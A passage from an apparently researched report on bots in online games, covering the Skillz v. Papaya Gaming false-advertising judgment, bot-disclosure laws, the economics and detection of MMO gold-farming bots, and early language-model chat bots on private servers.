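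Judge Denise Cote, who heard the case in New York, discussed this evidence in several opinions. In October 2025, she refused Papaya's request to decide the case in its favour without a trial (Cote, 2025, *Skillz Platform Inc. v. Papaya Gaming, Ltd*). At that stage a judge must read disputed evidence in the way most favourable to the other side, here Skillz, but Papaya did not dispute that it had used bots. Cote wrote another opinion in July 2026, after a jury had found for Skillz. The law professor Tushnet (2026) summarizes and quotes that opinion in *false advertising in online games leads to over $700 million award*.

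### Liquidity bots and tailored bots

Each player in a solitaire tournament plays alone with the same deck, and the company compares the scores. A tournament cannot finish until enough people have played, which is a serious problem for a new company with few customers.

Papaya used liquidity bots to fill empty places so that a tournament could close. They did much the same job as the bots that fill matches in free games, but for a commercial purpose. Papaya wrote in an internal document that tournaments should finish in a reasonable time so that players could spend their winnings on entering more of them.

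Papaya used tailored bots to fix results. It chose the rank at which a particular player should finish and gave the other entrants scores that would produce it. All the other entrants had to be bots, because a single real opponent's score could have changed the player's rank. Papaya might let a player on a losing streak win to encourage them to keep paying.

Between 2021 and 2024, Papaya held 2.6 billion tournaments and used tailored bots in more than 630 million of them, about a quarter. The share must have been higher while Papaya was using bots, because the total includes 2024, when it had stopped. Papaya had roughly 11 million human players, so there were about 57 tournaments with tailored bots for each player. More than half of the players entered at least one tournament that Papaya had designed for them to lose, and more than 7.3 million entered at least one designed for them to win.

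Over the same four years, bots made up more than 13 million of the participants, which suggests a base rate of about 54%. That rate is a poor measure of how often a player faced bots, because Papaya could enter the same bot as often as it liked and every opponent in a tailored tournament was a bot. Papaya used bots about 90% of the time in 2021 and still had them in roughly half of its cash tournaments just before it stopped using them. It advertised that it had awarded $6.7 billion in prizes, but it paid customers only about $2 billion.

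### What players could see

Papaya's players had almost no evidence for judging whether an opponent was a bot. In *"fair and skill-based" may falsely imply absence of bots in online gaming*, Tushnet (2024) quotes the court's description of the bots as "essentially scores designated by Papaya's algorithms", to which the company added usernames and profiles. The bots did not play solitaire, so there were no moves or pauses to examine. Tushnet also summarizes allegations that Papaya gave players no way to chat and no access to an opponent's past games, while Skillz offered both.

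A single invented score can be indistinguishable from a real one. If Papaya had drawn its bots' scores at random from those of real players, the total variation distance between the distributions of single bot and human scores would have been zero, and even an ideal judge shown one score could only have guessed whether it came from a bot.

Some players became suspicious anyway. *Papaya Gaming Lawsuit* (2025), a complaint against the company, lists as reasons nonsensical usernames, profile pictures that did not match the usernames, and unrealistic winning scores that often appeared only after the losing player had finished. The names and pictures are weak evidence, since people choose odd ones too. The late scores are more suggestive, because Papaya could be sure of beating a player narrowly only once it knew that player's score. But the winning score also comes late in an honest tournament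 whenever the best player plays last.

The complaint also cites a user who built a bot that, it argues, should easily have beaten any human. The bot won only 35 of the 427 Papaya games it entered, or 8.2%. That would be extraordinary in two-player contests, but Papaya ran tournaments of about twelve players, and in a tournament of twelve equally good players each would win 8.3% of the time. Honest matchmaking would also have given a strong bot strong opponents, which would lower its win rate.

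A record of many tournaments would have been better evidence. Tailored results depended on what Papaya wanted for a player, so someone who kept notes might have found that wins tended to follow losing streaks, or that playing better did not help. One Papaya employee, worried about a similar pattern, wrote that the bots' winning margins should be "smaller and less obvious to our players". Executives also had the bots' profiles changed to look more human. Complaints from observant players may therefore have made the bots harder for others to notice.

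The suspicious players were right, but in large part because bots were so common. In 2021, a player who accused tournaments at random of containing bots would have been right about nine times in ten.

Cote counts more than 200 replies in which Papaya assured customers that it did not use bots, including one to a customer who had asked whether every opponent was a real player or whether computers sometimes played. When another customer demanded a direct answer, executives decided to say that the platform had "real players" and to blame rare cases of players using automated systems, although the bots customers had noticed were Papaya's own.

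Papaya told its customer service staff to pass any complaint mentioning "bot" or "AI" to management, and it removed posts about bots from its Facebook group. It also closed the accounts of two players who had voiced suspicions. Andrey Birman, Papaya's co-founder and chief technology officer, had said that one of the players "smells like trouble". Papaya's representative later called the denials a mistake by the company that handled its customer support. Papaya's executives did not support this account under oath and instead used their constitutional right to remain silent.

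Even Skillz, which knew the business well and was losing ground to Papaya, did not suspect the bots until 2023, four years after Papaya started using them. Papaya's own records proved that it used bots, but Skillz could demand those records only after suing. Papaya was slow to hand them over, and Skillz learned during the trial that Papaya had wrongly blacked out highly relevant passages.

### Papaya's defence

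Papaya argued that it had never advertised its games as free of bots. Cote answered that the question was how a reasonable customer would understand the advertising. Papaya had called its games "fair" and "skill-based" and its entrants "players" and "individuals" over the age of 18. A jury could find such statements false by necessary implication, meaning that the words, read in context, unambiguously convey something untrue.

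Papaya's expert had also concluded that skill mattered more than chance in its tournaments, with or without bots. Cote replied that tailored bots let Papaya make players win or lose regardless of how well they played. The expert could still be right on average, since most of the tournaments had no tailored bots, but skill didn't decide the outcome for a player whose result Papaya had already chosen.

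Whether Papaya had a financial interest in who won is harder to assess. It had told players that it had "no vested interest" in the outcome. Its representative testified that the company earned less from sessions with bots, because bots pay no entry fees, and its experts said the bots increased the total prize money people received. Judge Cote left the question to the jury.

This testimony could be true and the advertising still false. Suppose five people pay $1 each to compete for a $4 prize. The company keeps $1 whoever wins, so it has no reason to prefer one player to another. If bots replace four of the people, the company gains $1 when a bot wins and loses $3 when the remaining person wins. If that person has a fair one-in-five chance, the company earns an average of 20 cents per tournament, down from $1. But it is now $4 better off when the person loses, and it can use tailored bots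 to choose the result.

This is also why disclosing its bots would have hurt Papaya far more than it would hurt a free game, which risks only disappointing some players. The operator of a skill game should earn the same whoever wins, whereas a gambling house has a stake in the outcome. Papaya had assured app stores and payment processors that its games would probably not count as gambling under federal law and most state laws, without mentioning its bots. Cote wrote that if Papaya had disclosed them, it might have faced gambling regulation and taxes and lost access to the app stores.

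Papaya's last argument was that bots are so common in the industry that customers "fully expect" them. Cote found that this did not address the evidence of deception. Oriel Bachar, Papaya's co-founder and chief executive, continued to make a similar case in an interview with the Israeli newspaper Globes (Shafir and Weizberg, 2026). He defended the use of non-human players, described a tactic common in the industry, and said that Papaya had not operated in secret.

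### What players expected, and what they said they would do

Skillz commissioned two surveys from the economist Andreas Groehn. The first covered 400 people who had played at least one of four games that Skillz and Papaya offer. Of these, 45.8% believed that the game had only human players after watching one of Papaya's video advertisements, and 60% believed it after reading a description assembled from Papaya's public statements. These figures do not support the claim that customers fully expect bots, but many respondents did not assume that every player was human.

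In *claims about game provider's bot use in "fair" and "skill-based" games*, Tushnet points out that the survey lacked a control, such as an advertisement describing only how the game worked. Without one, nobody can tell how much of the belief came from Papaya's words rather than from what people already thought. The survey also took place in April 2025, more than a year after Skillz sued, so some respondents may have heard about the bots.

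The second survey asked 500 people how they would react if they learned that some opponents in a real-money game, whom they had thought human, were bots. It asked half whether they would stop playing and the other half whether they would continue. For comparison, Groehn asked the same questions about having to wait an hour for the result of a game.

| Answer | Some opponents were bots | One-hour wait for the result | Difference |
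|---|---|---|---|
| Likely or very likely to stop | 66.8% | 54.8% | 12.0 points |
| Unlikely or very unlikely to continue | 51.2% | 40.8% | 10.4 points |

The 66.8% figure is the most favourable to Skillz. It falls by more than 15 points when people are asked about continuing instead of stopping, and Tushnet doubts that such surveys support more than qualitative conclusions. More than half of the people asked about stopping also said they would probably stop because of an hour's wait, so people may say they would leave more readily than they actually leave.

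Survey respondents objected more to hidden bots than to long waits, but only by 10 to 12 points. The comparison is useful because liquidity bots solved the problem of long waits. Papaya complained that the survey measured anger at deception rather than dislike of bots. The objection is reasonable because the survey had no question about a game that announced its bots from the start.

### The verdict, the award and the appeal

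On 23 April 2026, the jury awarded Skillz $420 million in damages. Perkins Coie's *Skillz v. Papaya Gaming* (2026) calls this the largest award ever under the Lanham Act, the federal law that lets companies sue over false advertising. The jury also advised Judge Cote that Papaya had made $719 million in unjust profits. In July, Cote ordered Papaya to pay that sum instead of the damages, plus about $10.1 million in legal fees. Regulatory Oversight's *When Skill Based Isn't* (2026) explains that a plaintiff may choose to recover such profits, a remedy called disgorgement, in place of damages.

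The $719 million is a rough estimate. Skillz's expert, Jim Bergman, calculated that Skillz had spent 2.10 times as much as Papaya to attract each paying user. Bergman attributed the whole difference to bots and divided Papaya's yearly growth rate by 2.10 to estimate how fast it would have grown without them. Papaya objected that a better interface, its use of social media or its loyalty programmes could also have made customers cheaper to attract. Cote ruled that such objections affected how much weight the estimate deserved, not whether the jury could hear it.

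Bots mattered most at the beginning. Papaya's damages expert said the number of tournaments fell by only 20% after the company turned the bots off. Cote took this as a sign that Papaya was still profiting from customers it had gained by deception. The small drop also suggests that a cash game can do without bots once it has enough human players.

Skillz wanted the court to ban Papaya from using bots. Cote refused on 29 July because the case concerned false advertising, not the use of bots itself. Skillz had also asked for a notice about the bots and Papaya's denials to be shown to every Papaya user for six months. Cote refused this too, because the false advertising had ended more than two years earlier, Skillz had not shown how many current players had seen it, and the notice would have promoted Skillz over other competitors.

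Papaya announced in July that it would appeal, as CTech's *Papaya ordered to pay $719 million in Skillz dispute* reports. In August it was preparing to take the case to the Second Circuit federal appeals court, according to CTech's *Papaya Gaming wins U.S. bankruptcy protection after $719 million ruling* (2026).

By then Papaya had also sought protection from its creditors in Israel and the United States. Mobilegamer.biz's *US court blocks Papaya from moving money out of the US* (2026) reports that in October a Delaware court restricted payments from Papaya's American accounts, after finding that the company had moved more than $70 million to Israel in the months before the trial. On 17 November, a Tel Aviv court considered Papaya's latest plan for paying its debts. Shafir (2026) reports in Globes that the judge stressed the importance of keeping the company running and told Skillz, which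 opposed the plan, to offer a concrete alternative. The award may shrink on appeal, and Skillz may not collect all of it.

The players have received far less. They cannot sue under the Lanham Act, which requires a plaintiff to have suffered harm to its sales or commercial reputation. They brought a separate class action, which led to the agreement described in *$15M Papaya Gaming Settlement Ends Class Action Over Alleged Use of Bots*. The court planned to consider final approval in March 2026. Split equally among 11 million people, $15 million would be about $1.36 each before legal costs.

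Other cases have revealed less about bots. Skillz made similar allegations in a patent lawsuit against AviaGames, another maker of cash solitaire and bingo games. Bloomberg Law's *Papaya Counters Skillz Lawsuit With Its Own Bot Accusations* (2024) reports that the case ended in an $80 million settlement. Because the lawsuit was about patents, the size of the settlement is poor evidence of whether AviaGames used bots.

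Papaya, in turn, accused Skillz of falsely advertising that it kept bots off its platform. Skillz won on that claim in November 2025 because Papaya had not shown that the statements harmed it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Skillz Defeats Papaya’s Counterclaims in Row Over Bots in Games* (2025). That reason leaves open whether the accusation was true.

Skillz has also sued Voodoo, which advertised "no bots allowed", an explicit promise that Papaya's advertising had avoided. In February 2026, a magistrate judge recommended against an injunction solely because Skillz had waited too long to ask for one (Tushnet, 2026, *delay still defeats Lanham Act presumption of irreparable harm*).

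### What companies must disclose

The judgment against Papaya penalizes misleading advertising, so it does not require every game company to label its bots and offers little help against one that never suggests its players are all human. Some newer laws require disclosure directly, but legislators wrote most of them with chatbots in mind.

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Companies that provide AI systems intended to interact directly with people must design them so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The rule is not limited to conversation, so it could cover an opponent that plays without speaking.

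Whether the Act covers a bot depends largely on how the bot works. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to produce its output, and its preamble excludes software that only follows rules written by people. The definition therefore probably covers a learned agent but not a script that walks a fixed route. Papaya's bots would be a doubtful case even if a learning system had chosen their scores, because it is hard to say that a number in a results table interacts with anybody.

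The Act also requires companies to inform people no later than the first interaction. Players of *PUBG* can identify bots from the match records, but only after the match, which would be too late for any bot that Article 50 covers. A notice before the match that some opponents are AI might be enough. The article does not specify whether the company must also reveal which ones, and a general notice would leave players guessing about each opponent.

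California's bot law, in force since July 2019, prohibits using a bot to communicate or interact with people online with intent to mislead them about its artificial identity. It applies only if the purpose is also to deceive them about the content of the communication in order to sell something or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. The law defines bots by their accounts' actions as well as their posts, so a game bot that never posts messages could still be covered. Papaya wanted people to pay for more tournaments, but a court would also have to accept that a false name, profile and score are the content of a communication. The law would not apply to bots in a free game that sold nothing.

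In January 2026, California added a law that requires operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think it human. The law exempts video-game bots that can talk only about the game, so it does not cover silent opponents and would probably not cover a bot that only taunted people about the match, like the ones in Activision's patent application.

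In Utah, a business that uses generative AI to deal with customers must say so when a customer clearly asks. Papaya's customers asked this kind of question, but the law covers AI that communicates with people, so a silent opponent would again fall outside it.

Maine's 2025 law has the broadest wording. It covers chatbots and "any other computer technology" that a business uses in trade in a way that could make a reasonable consumer believe they are dealing with a human. The business must clearly notify the consumer that they are not. Because the rule does not require the bot to speak or to use a particular technology, it could apply to a silent opponent in a paid tournament, and perhaps even to an invented score with a human name. Whether an ordinary match in a free game counts as trade is much less certain.

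## How bots spread through massively multiplayer games

Players run most of the bots in MMOs, and the operator tries to find them, whereas Papaya ran its own. Such bots are almost as old as online worlds. Players first used them to improve their characters and later to make money.

### From text worlds to *Lineage*

In the text worlds of the late 1980s and early 1990s, players typed commands and saw the results as lines of text, so a program could read the game as easily as a person could. Julia, a chatbot that roamed TinyMUD, was unusual because it was built to talk. Many players used simpler programs that sent a set command whenever a certain line appeared, such as the command to drink a potion when the character's health fell. Other players could sometimes expose such a program by producing the line themselves and watching the character react at once.

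In *Ultima Online* (1997), a graphical world shared by thousands of people, characters got better at a skill by using it. Players therefore set up macros, which are recorded sequences of clicks and keystrokes, to repeat one action all night. Staff called game masters looked for characters that kept working but did not answer when spoken to. This was a small Turing test, and most macros failed it because they could not talk.

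In *Lineage* (1998) and *EverQuest* (1999), players spent much of their time killing monsters that reappeared in the same places and dropped money and items, so hunting became the main use for bots. *EverQuest* players were soon selling the game's money on eBay, which gave people who had no interest in playing a reason to run bots. In South Korea, where *Lineage* was very popular, organized groups that Koreans call workshops began to run many accounts at once. Players recognized the workshops' characters because they stood in one hunting ground all day, attacked whatever appeared and ignored everybody.

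### Glider

*World of Warcraft*, which Blizzard released in November 2004, gave bots a much larger market. Michael Donnelly, a player, wrote its best-known bot, Glider, for his own use in March 2005. *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment* (Callahan, 2010), the appeal ruling on the program, explains that the owner set where Glider would hunt and when it would fight. Glider then moved the mouse and pressed the keys, so the owner could go to a film and come back to a stronger character.

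Donnelly's company, MDY, began selling Glider that summer for $15 to $25. In September 2005 Blizzard introduced Warden, a program that looked for forbidden software, and banned most Glider users. MDY changed Glider to avoid detection and charged $5 a month for extra protection. After that, Warden detected Glider only occasionally. By September 2008 MDY had sold 120,000 licences and taken in $3.5 million.

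Donnelly explained the strategy in an email in November 2005. Blizzard had a limited number of programmers, so MDY wanted to "make it bad business" to spend their time finding Glider. He also counted on Blizzard's fear of banning innocent customers. A detector with a low false alarm rate has to let doubtful cases go, so a bot that stays among them is fairly safe.

Players noticed bots even when Warden failed to detect them. Blizzard said it had received 465,000 complaints about bots between December 2004 and March 2008 and spent $940,000 a year answering them, or about $7 per complaint. Only a few thousand complaints named Glider, although both companies agreed that it was the main bot in the game. Players could evidently see that a character was behaving like a machine without knowing which program controlled it, but the number of complaints does not show how often they were right.

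A district court ordered MDY to pay $6.5 million and to stop distributing Glider. In December 2010 the appeals court overturned much of that judgment. It held that players who automated play with Glider broke their contract with Blizzard but did not infringe its copyright, so MDY was not liable for infringement. However, the court upheld MDY's liability under a federal law against selling tools that get around technical access controls, because MDY had helped Glider evade Warden.

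Bots remained in *World of Warcraft* after Glider's end. In early 2024 a YouTuber filmed a seemingly endless stream of them passing through Stormwind, a main city in *World of Warcraft Classic*, a re-creation of the early game. Mein-MMO's *WoW* reports that the city had more farming bots than players. One video of one city cannot establish that, but it shows how easily viewers recognized bots moving in large numbers.

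### How gold farming pays

Many Glider users wanted only a stronger character, but gold farms operate for income. Park, Park and Kim (2020) explain in *Understand Watchdogs* that farms attract buyers by charging less than the game company's official prices.

The best evidence on these bots comes from *Aion*, a Korean MMO from NCSoft. In *Multimodal Game Bot Detection using User Behavioral Characteristics*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2016) studied 88 days of the game's logs from 2010. NCSoft had identified 7,702 of the 49,739 characters as bots, or 15%. Some played for 24 hours without a break, and 60% of the bots gathered more than 5,000 items in a day, an average of at least one every 17 seconds around the clock. People hardly ever gathered more than 1,000. The bots also earned far fewer of the points that raise a player's rank, and those points cannot be sold.

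Whether a gold-gathering bot makes money depends mostly on how long it lasts. Suppose, using invented figures, that it gathers gold worth $1.00 a day and that its share of the computer, electricity and internet connection costs $0.40 a day. If a new account costs $6, including the time needed to make the character useful, the bot must last ten days to break even.

| Days until the ban | Gold sold | Running costs | New account | Profit | Price of a day's gold needed to break even |
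|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $5 | $2 | $6 | −$3 | $1.60 |
| 10 | $10 | $4 | $6 | $0 | $1.00 |
| 20 | $20 | $8 | $6 | $6 | $0.70 |
| 40 | $40 | $16 | $6 | $18 | $0.55 |

The account earns $0.60 a day after running costs, so it pays for itself in ten days. Even if a company catches every bot on the fortieth day, the farm still makes a profit of three times what each account cost.

A bot farm can treat ban waves, in which the company closes many accounts on the same day, as a regular expense. A farm with 1,000 accounts can replace them all for $6,000, which it earns in ten days after running costs. If a wave comes every 40 days, the farm still makes $18,000 between waves after replacing its accounts.

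The wave also raises the price of gold, because fewer bots are working and less gold reaches buyers. If a day's gold now sells for $1.30, the first farms to return make $12 from an account that lasts 20 days, instead of $6. More farms then join them and the price falls again. Over time it should settle near the price in the last column, where a typical farm just covers its costs. Catching bots after 20 days instead of 40 would raise that price from $0.55 to $0.70, or 27%. Buyers would presumably buy somewhat less, but farming would continue.

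To stop it, the company has to ban accounts before they earn back their cost, even at the highest price buyers will accept. It can find bots sooner or make accounts more expensive. Refunds make accounts cheaper. According to Inven Global's *Under Siege by Bot Farms*, workshops in *Lineage Classic* pay the monthly subscription, get the money back once the company detects them, and return with new accounts. If a farm in the example recovered $5 of its $6, an account would earn back its cost in less than two days.

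The company can also punish buyers. Years ago Jagex, the British developer of *RuneScape*, announced in its *Bots and Real-World Trading Update* that it had banned 19,075 accounts and would start banning people who bought gold. A ban hurts a buyer far more than it hurts a farm, because a buyer usually has a character worth keeping.

### *RuneScape*'s mass removal

*RuneScape*, which opened in 2001, ran in a web browser and was free to try. Its bots cut trees, mined ore and did other simple jobs. Many were reflection bots, which read the positions of trees and other objects from the running game's code instead of looking at the screen. In October 2011 Jagex announced an update called ClusterFlutterer that would stop reflection bots from working. In *Bot-Busting and Bonuses For All*, Jagex said they made up 98% of the game's bots and called Tuesday, 25 October, "bot-nuking day".

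The update rearranged the code that the bots relied on and, according to the RuneScape Wiki, left false code for them to read. Broken bots behaved strangely, so anyone watching could spot them. Jagex banned accounts at the same time, and Guinness World Records' *Most bots banned in a week* credits the company with 7.7 million bans that week.

Other figures from the event are less clear. PC Gamer's *Runescape bot nuking event bans 1.5 million bots in one day* puts 1.5 million bans on the Tuesday, but Jagex had already claimed more than 1.5 million in its announcement the week before. The reported rate of 9,000 bans a minute would have produced 1.5 million in under three hours, so Jagex cannot have kept it up for long. The weekly total of 7.7 million is easier to believe. People were creating between 100,000 and 200,000 bot accounts a day, enough to reach that total in about 40 to 80 days,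 and bots often lasted for weeks.

Jagex's chief executive, Mark Gerhard, wrote under his staff name in *Mod MMG on Myths and Misconceptions* that about 95% of *RuneScape*'s bots disappeared overnight after the update, but that their developers adapted and the bots were back to their old volumes within a year. A couple of weeks after the update, Daniel Clough, who was in charge of the game, had told Engadget's *Free for All* (2011) that Jagex was "extremely confident" it would stay free of bots.

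The removal worked at first because it broke the software that nearly all the bots shared. It did not last because a developer has to get around an update only once for every customer's bot to work again. Some developers gave up. Jagex published a statement from the makers of iBot, who had been unable to repair their program after the update and surrendered their websites, code and customer records to end a lawsuit. But other developers remained, and there was still demand for gold.

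The later measures did more to change the costs. Gerhard wrote that the new accounts did not last as long as the old ones, and that from 2013 Jagex could detect every bot within hours "with 100% certainty". No company can be sure it detects every bot, because it would need another way to count the ones it missed. Jagex then waited a few days before each ban so that bot makers could not work out how their bots had been detected. But the delay also let bots earn more money. In the earlier example, five extra days would give the farm another $3 per account.

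In September 2013 Jagex also introduced Bonds, which players can buy with real money and sell to others for in-game gold. This gave buyers a legal source of gold and took customers away from the farms. Gerhard said that bot activity had fallen to record lows by the time he wrote, though he was about to turn to *Old School RuneScape*, the older version of the game. Jagex introduced faster bans and Bonds in the same year, so it is impossible to tell from its figures which reduced bot activity more.

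### South Korea's law against bot programs

Blizzard and Jagex had to sue bot makers themselves, but South Korea made selling bots a crime. Its *Game Industry Promotion Act* (2018) prohibits distributing, or making for distribution, programs that the game company has not approved and that are meant to disrupt a game's normal operation. A separate clause, aimed at the gold trade, prohibits running a business that turns certain kinds of game money into real money.

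Reports differ on the maximum penalty. When parliament passed the rule on programs, MCV's *50 million KRW or 5 years in prison* gave it as five years in prison or a fine of 50 million won. But Lee, a reporter for *Digital Today*, wrote in March 2026 that it was one year or 10 million won, and that a 2024 bill would raise it to five years or 50 million. Lee is more likely to be right, since the bill would be unnecessary if the higher penalty already applied. Critics consider 10 million won, roughly $7,000, too little to deter sellers who earn many times as much.

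Korean law does not punish people who only use a bot, as KOCCA's *Legislation Introduced to Penalize 'Game Hack' Users* confirms. KOCCA is the government agency that supports Korea's content industries. Game companies have tried to use the general offence of obstructing a business against bot users instead. NCSoft filed criminal complaints against five *Aion 2* users in December 2025 and, according to Inven Global's *NCSOFT Moves Forward With Second Round of Legal Action*, against seven more later. These twelve people are very few compared with the number of accounts the company has restricted.

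Several members of parliament have proposed punishing users directly. One withdrew a bill after a dispute about how many people it would cover, and by March 2026 parliament was discussing another, limited to habitual users who seriously disrupt other people's play. Even a strict law would have little effect on farms abroad, because many of them use services that hide their location and register with stolen Korean identities, which would lead police to the victims of the theft first.

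### The counts of 2025 and 2026

In *Lineage Classic*, a revival of the 1998 game, cheap accounts left bot farms with little need to hide. NCSoft released the game in early 2026, and the farms arrived almost at once. They gave their characters short names that differed only in the number at the end, from 1 up to 40. By late April one series, "Mul-ori" ("duck"), had passed 100. Inven Global's *'Mul-ori' (Water Duck) Go Away!* explains that the bots' owners had stopped bothering to disguise the names. Players could recognize the bots by name without studying how they moved. Some players used their pets to get the bots killed or blocked the bots' paths to hunting grounds.

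NCSoft restricted 1.5 million accounts during two weeks in February, according to Inven Global's *NCSoft’s Lineage Classic Launches Clean Campaign, Sanctions 1.5 Million Accounts*. On 16 April it announced another 150,000 permanent bans and the first stage of real-name checks, Inven Global's *Phased Introduction of Real-Name Authentication! Lineage Classic Strengthens Response to Abnormal Gameplay* reports. On 29 April it stopped everybody from creating new characters on 27 servers. Unlike the bans, this was aimed at the bot farms' ability to replace what they lost, but it also kept out new human players.

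Other new games had the same trouble in the autumn. *흥행 '도깨비의세계' 6만 계정 차단…불법 이용과 전쟁* (심, 2026) reports that Kakao Games permanently banned more than 60,000 accounts in the first 19 days of its MMO *도깨비의세계* ("World of Dokkaebi"). For *Aion 2*, 2game.info's *AION 2のRMT処分に通貨の回収を追加へ 足りなければ残高マイナスも* (2026) adds up 16 notices from the game's publisher on Steam.

| Game | Period | Accounts | What the count includes |
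|---|---|---|---|
| *RuneScape* | One week in October 2011 | 7.7 million | Bots and gold farmers |
| *Lineage Classic* | Launch to 19 March 2026 | about 3.62 million | Sanctions, extra identity checks and moves to an in-game jail |
| *Aion 2* | Launch to 19 March 2026 | 1,372,512 | Restrictions in 125 rounds |
| *Aion 2*, notices on Steam | 11 October to 23 November 2026 | 162,393 | Bots, gold farming, unauthorized programs and real-money trading |
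| *도깨비의세계* | First 19 days, October 2026 | more than 60,000 | Permanent bans |

From 18 December, *Aion 2* is also due to take back money that players gained by breaking the rules. If a player has already spent the money, their character's balance can go below zero, and the character cannot sell goods on the exchange or move to another server until the debt is repaid. This will not affect a farm that has already emptied and abandoned an account, but it could reduce demand, since buyers may have to work off a debt on a character they value.

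### What ban counts leave out

These figures leave out the bots that nobody caught. When a company announces that it has banned 100,000 accounts, readers can't tell whether it found nearly all its bots or one in ten.

Even a perfect count of bans is not enough to work out how many bots were in the game at one time, because that also depends on how long each account lasted. If the farms replace every account they lose, the number of bots running is the number of bans per day multiplied by the average number of days an account lasts. The *Aion 2* notices on Steam come to about 3,700 restrictions a day. If all of those accounts were bots, about 7,400 would have been running at any moment if they lasted two days each, and about 74,000 if they lasted 20. The company does not publish how long they lasted.

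A rising number of bans can mean that detection is improving. A farm that keeps one bot running all year produces about 12 bans if each account lasts 30 days and 73 if each lasts five. Other players encounter one bot either way, but replacing accounts more often costs the owner far more.

*Lineage Classic* recorded 3.62 million measures against accounts, more than eleven times its early peak of 320,000 people and bots online at once. Most of these accounts were probably short-lived or hardly used, and some may be counted more than once. According to *2game.info*, the *Aion 2* notices likewise do not separate repeat entries, different offences or restrictions that the company later lifted.

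Some of the accounts may not have been bots. Kang and colleagues' *Aion* data contained 7,702 bots, while Park and colleagues counted 6,213 in data from nearly the same 88 days. NCSoft corrected its labels over time as players proved they were human, for instance through customer support. The two teams may also have selected characters differently, so the difference of 1,489 doesn't measure how many labels were wrong. However, a total announced on the day of a ban wave excludes any later corrections.

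### What bots do to the game itself

Bots can raise some prices and lower others in the same game. When they kill monsters that drop money, they add money to the game, and anything whose supply they do not increase becomes more expensive. When they gather ore or pelts, those goods become cheaper. Gerhard complained of both inflation and deflation when he explained the *RuneScape* removal.

In *Lineage Classic*, bots drove the prices of materials and ordinary equipment down to little more than what the game's own shops would pay. Players rely on selling such finds to buy potions for the next hunt, so a full day of play earned them less and less. The scrolls that strengthen weapons and armour still cost the same in adena, the game's currency, because the shops sell them at a fixed price. But anybody who bought adena with real money could now get many more scrolls for the same amount. As honest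 play became less rewarding and cheating became cheaper, the farms gained more customers.

Hunting grounds fill up because a monster can be killed only once before it reappears. Inven Global describes places in *Lineage Classic* that were suited to ten characters but held 20, 30 or even 50. The game has very little automatic hunting, so a person had to click on each monster before a program did. Server places were also limited, and a bot that never logs out takes one up all day. At weekends people waited more than ten hours to log in. Some players also began to fight one another over the few good spots that were left.

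Bots can be useful to other players because they gather raw materials that those players buy. When Engadget asked whether *RuneScape* players had replaced the supply from bots, Clough did not answer directly, but said that old ways of earning money were starting to work again and that players faced less competition for resources. Both changes would help players who gather materials, but players who only buy them probably paid more.

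Bots make population figures unreliable because they play for much longer than people do. Gerhard wrote that the average *RuneScape* player was online for about two hours on a weekday, while a farm's bot ran for 24, so one bot added as much to the number of players online as 12 people. After the 2011 bot removal, player activity fell by 60%. Even if bots accounted for the entire fall, they could have been far fewer than 60% of the accounts. If 11 of every 100 active accounts are bots that never stop, and the other 89 belong to people who play for two hours a day, the bots produce about 60% of the playing time.

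Bots make up 11% of accounts, but a player who meets a character at a random moment would be meeting a bot 60% of the time, and the share could be even higher at a popular mining spot. This estimate is rough because the 60% figure covers a few unusual days. Delays caused by the update may also have driven some people away, while bonus events brought others in.

### Why bots stayed silent, and what language models change

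These bots could make money without holding a conversation, because a farm's customers only want the gold. The people they met were also busy hunting and seldom spoke to strangers. Bots in *Aion* did form parties, groups that hunt together, but often with one another. Most bots stayed in a party for more than four hours on average, while most people stayed for less than two hours and twenty minutes.

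Silence put a bot at a disadvantage when players reported it or a game master came to speak to it. But in *RuneScape* before 2011, getting a bot banned took several weeks and a number of player reports. By then the bot had probably paid for itself, so its owner had little reason to program it to talk. Companies later relied more on software that examines play logs, where a bot that gathers 5,000 items a day is easy to find even if it chats pleasantly.

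Language models have made it easy for bots to chat, and fans of old games were quick to use them. In June 2026 a Reddit user described a private *World of Warcraft* server with 1,800 bots that quested, formed groups and chatted with people and with one another. Piwoński (2026), in *Ten serwer World of Warcraft wymknął się wszelkim schematom*, reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, generated the bots' chat. The owner was not a programmer and had set up nearly everything by following an AI's instructions. The account relies on what the owner wrote, and nobody seems to have tested how convincing the bots were.

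Tools for adding AI players are easy to obtain. *The Lab* (0xVe1L, 2026) provides an app that installs a private server with hundreds of AI players in a few clicks. *mod-playerbots-characters* (deseven) adds characters that remember conversations and track their relationships.

A farm could not simply move these bots to Blizzard's servers. On a private server, the bots are part of the server's own software, so they need no game window, and their owner has no reason to detect them. On a commercial server, each bot would need an account and would have to get past the company's checks. The 1,800 bots also did not deceive their owner, who chose to play with them. The server does show that one person can supply dialogue for a whole population of characters.

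Whether a farm would pay for this depends on how much earlier chat its bots keep track of. Suppose a bot answers 20 messages a day and its model costs $0.50 per million tokens (word fragments). If each answer uses 1,000 tokens, the chat costs one cent a day. But deseven recommends a model that can take in at least 32,000 tokens, and using all of them for every answer would cost 32 cents a day. The farm in the earlier example would then need about 21 days to recover the cost of an account, instead of ten. A farmer would probably choose the cheaper version, which can give short replies such as "lol yeah just farming" but keeps no record of who asked.

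Cheap automated chat could still help bots in a game where player reports lead to bans, or where the company treats a lack of social contact as a warning sign. Help with programming may matter more. Donnelly planned to make detection too expensive for Blizzard, and Jagex gained a year by breaking bot software that took people a long time to repair. If an AI system can repair a bot in an afternoon, such updates will gain the company much less time.

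It is unclear whether gold farms already use language models to chat on commercial servers. The ban notices and press reports from 2026 describe stolen identities, disguised connections and numbered names, but they mention no bots that held conversations. Bots that talked well would be less likely to end up in such reports, so some may exist. But the owners of "Mul-ori 1" and a hundred similarly named bots made no effort to give them convincing names.

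## Finding bots in records of play

A player may watch a suspicious character in an MMO for a few minutes, but the company that runs the game can look up weeks of its activity. *You Are a Game Bot!*, by Lee, Woo and colleagues, describes the logs of three NCSoft games. Each entry records what happened, when (to the millisecond), and which character did it. If the character gave something away, the entry also names the item and the recipient. In one week, 570,000 users of *Lineage* produced 28.5 billion entries, or about 50,000 per user.

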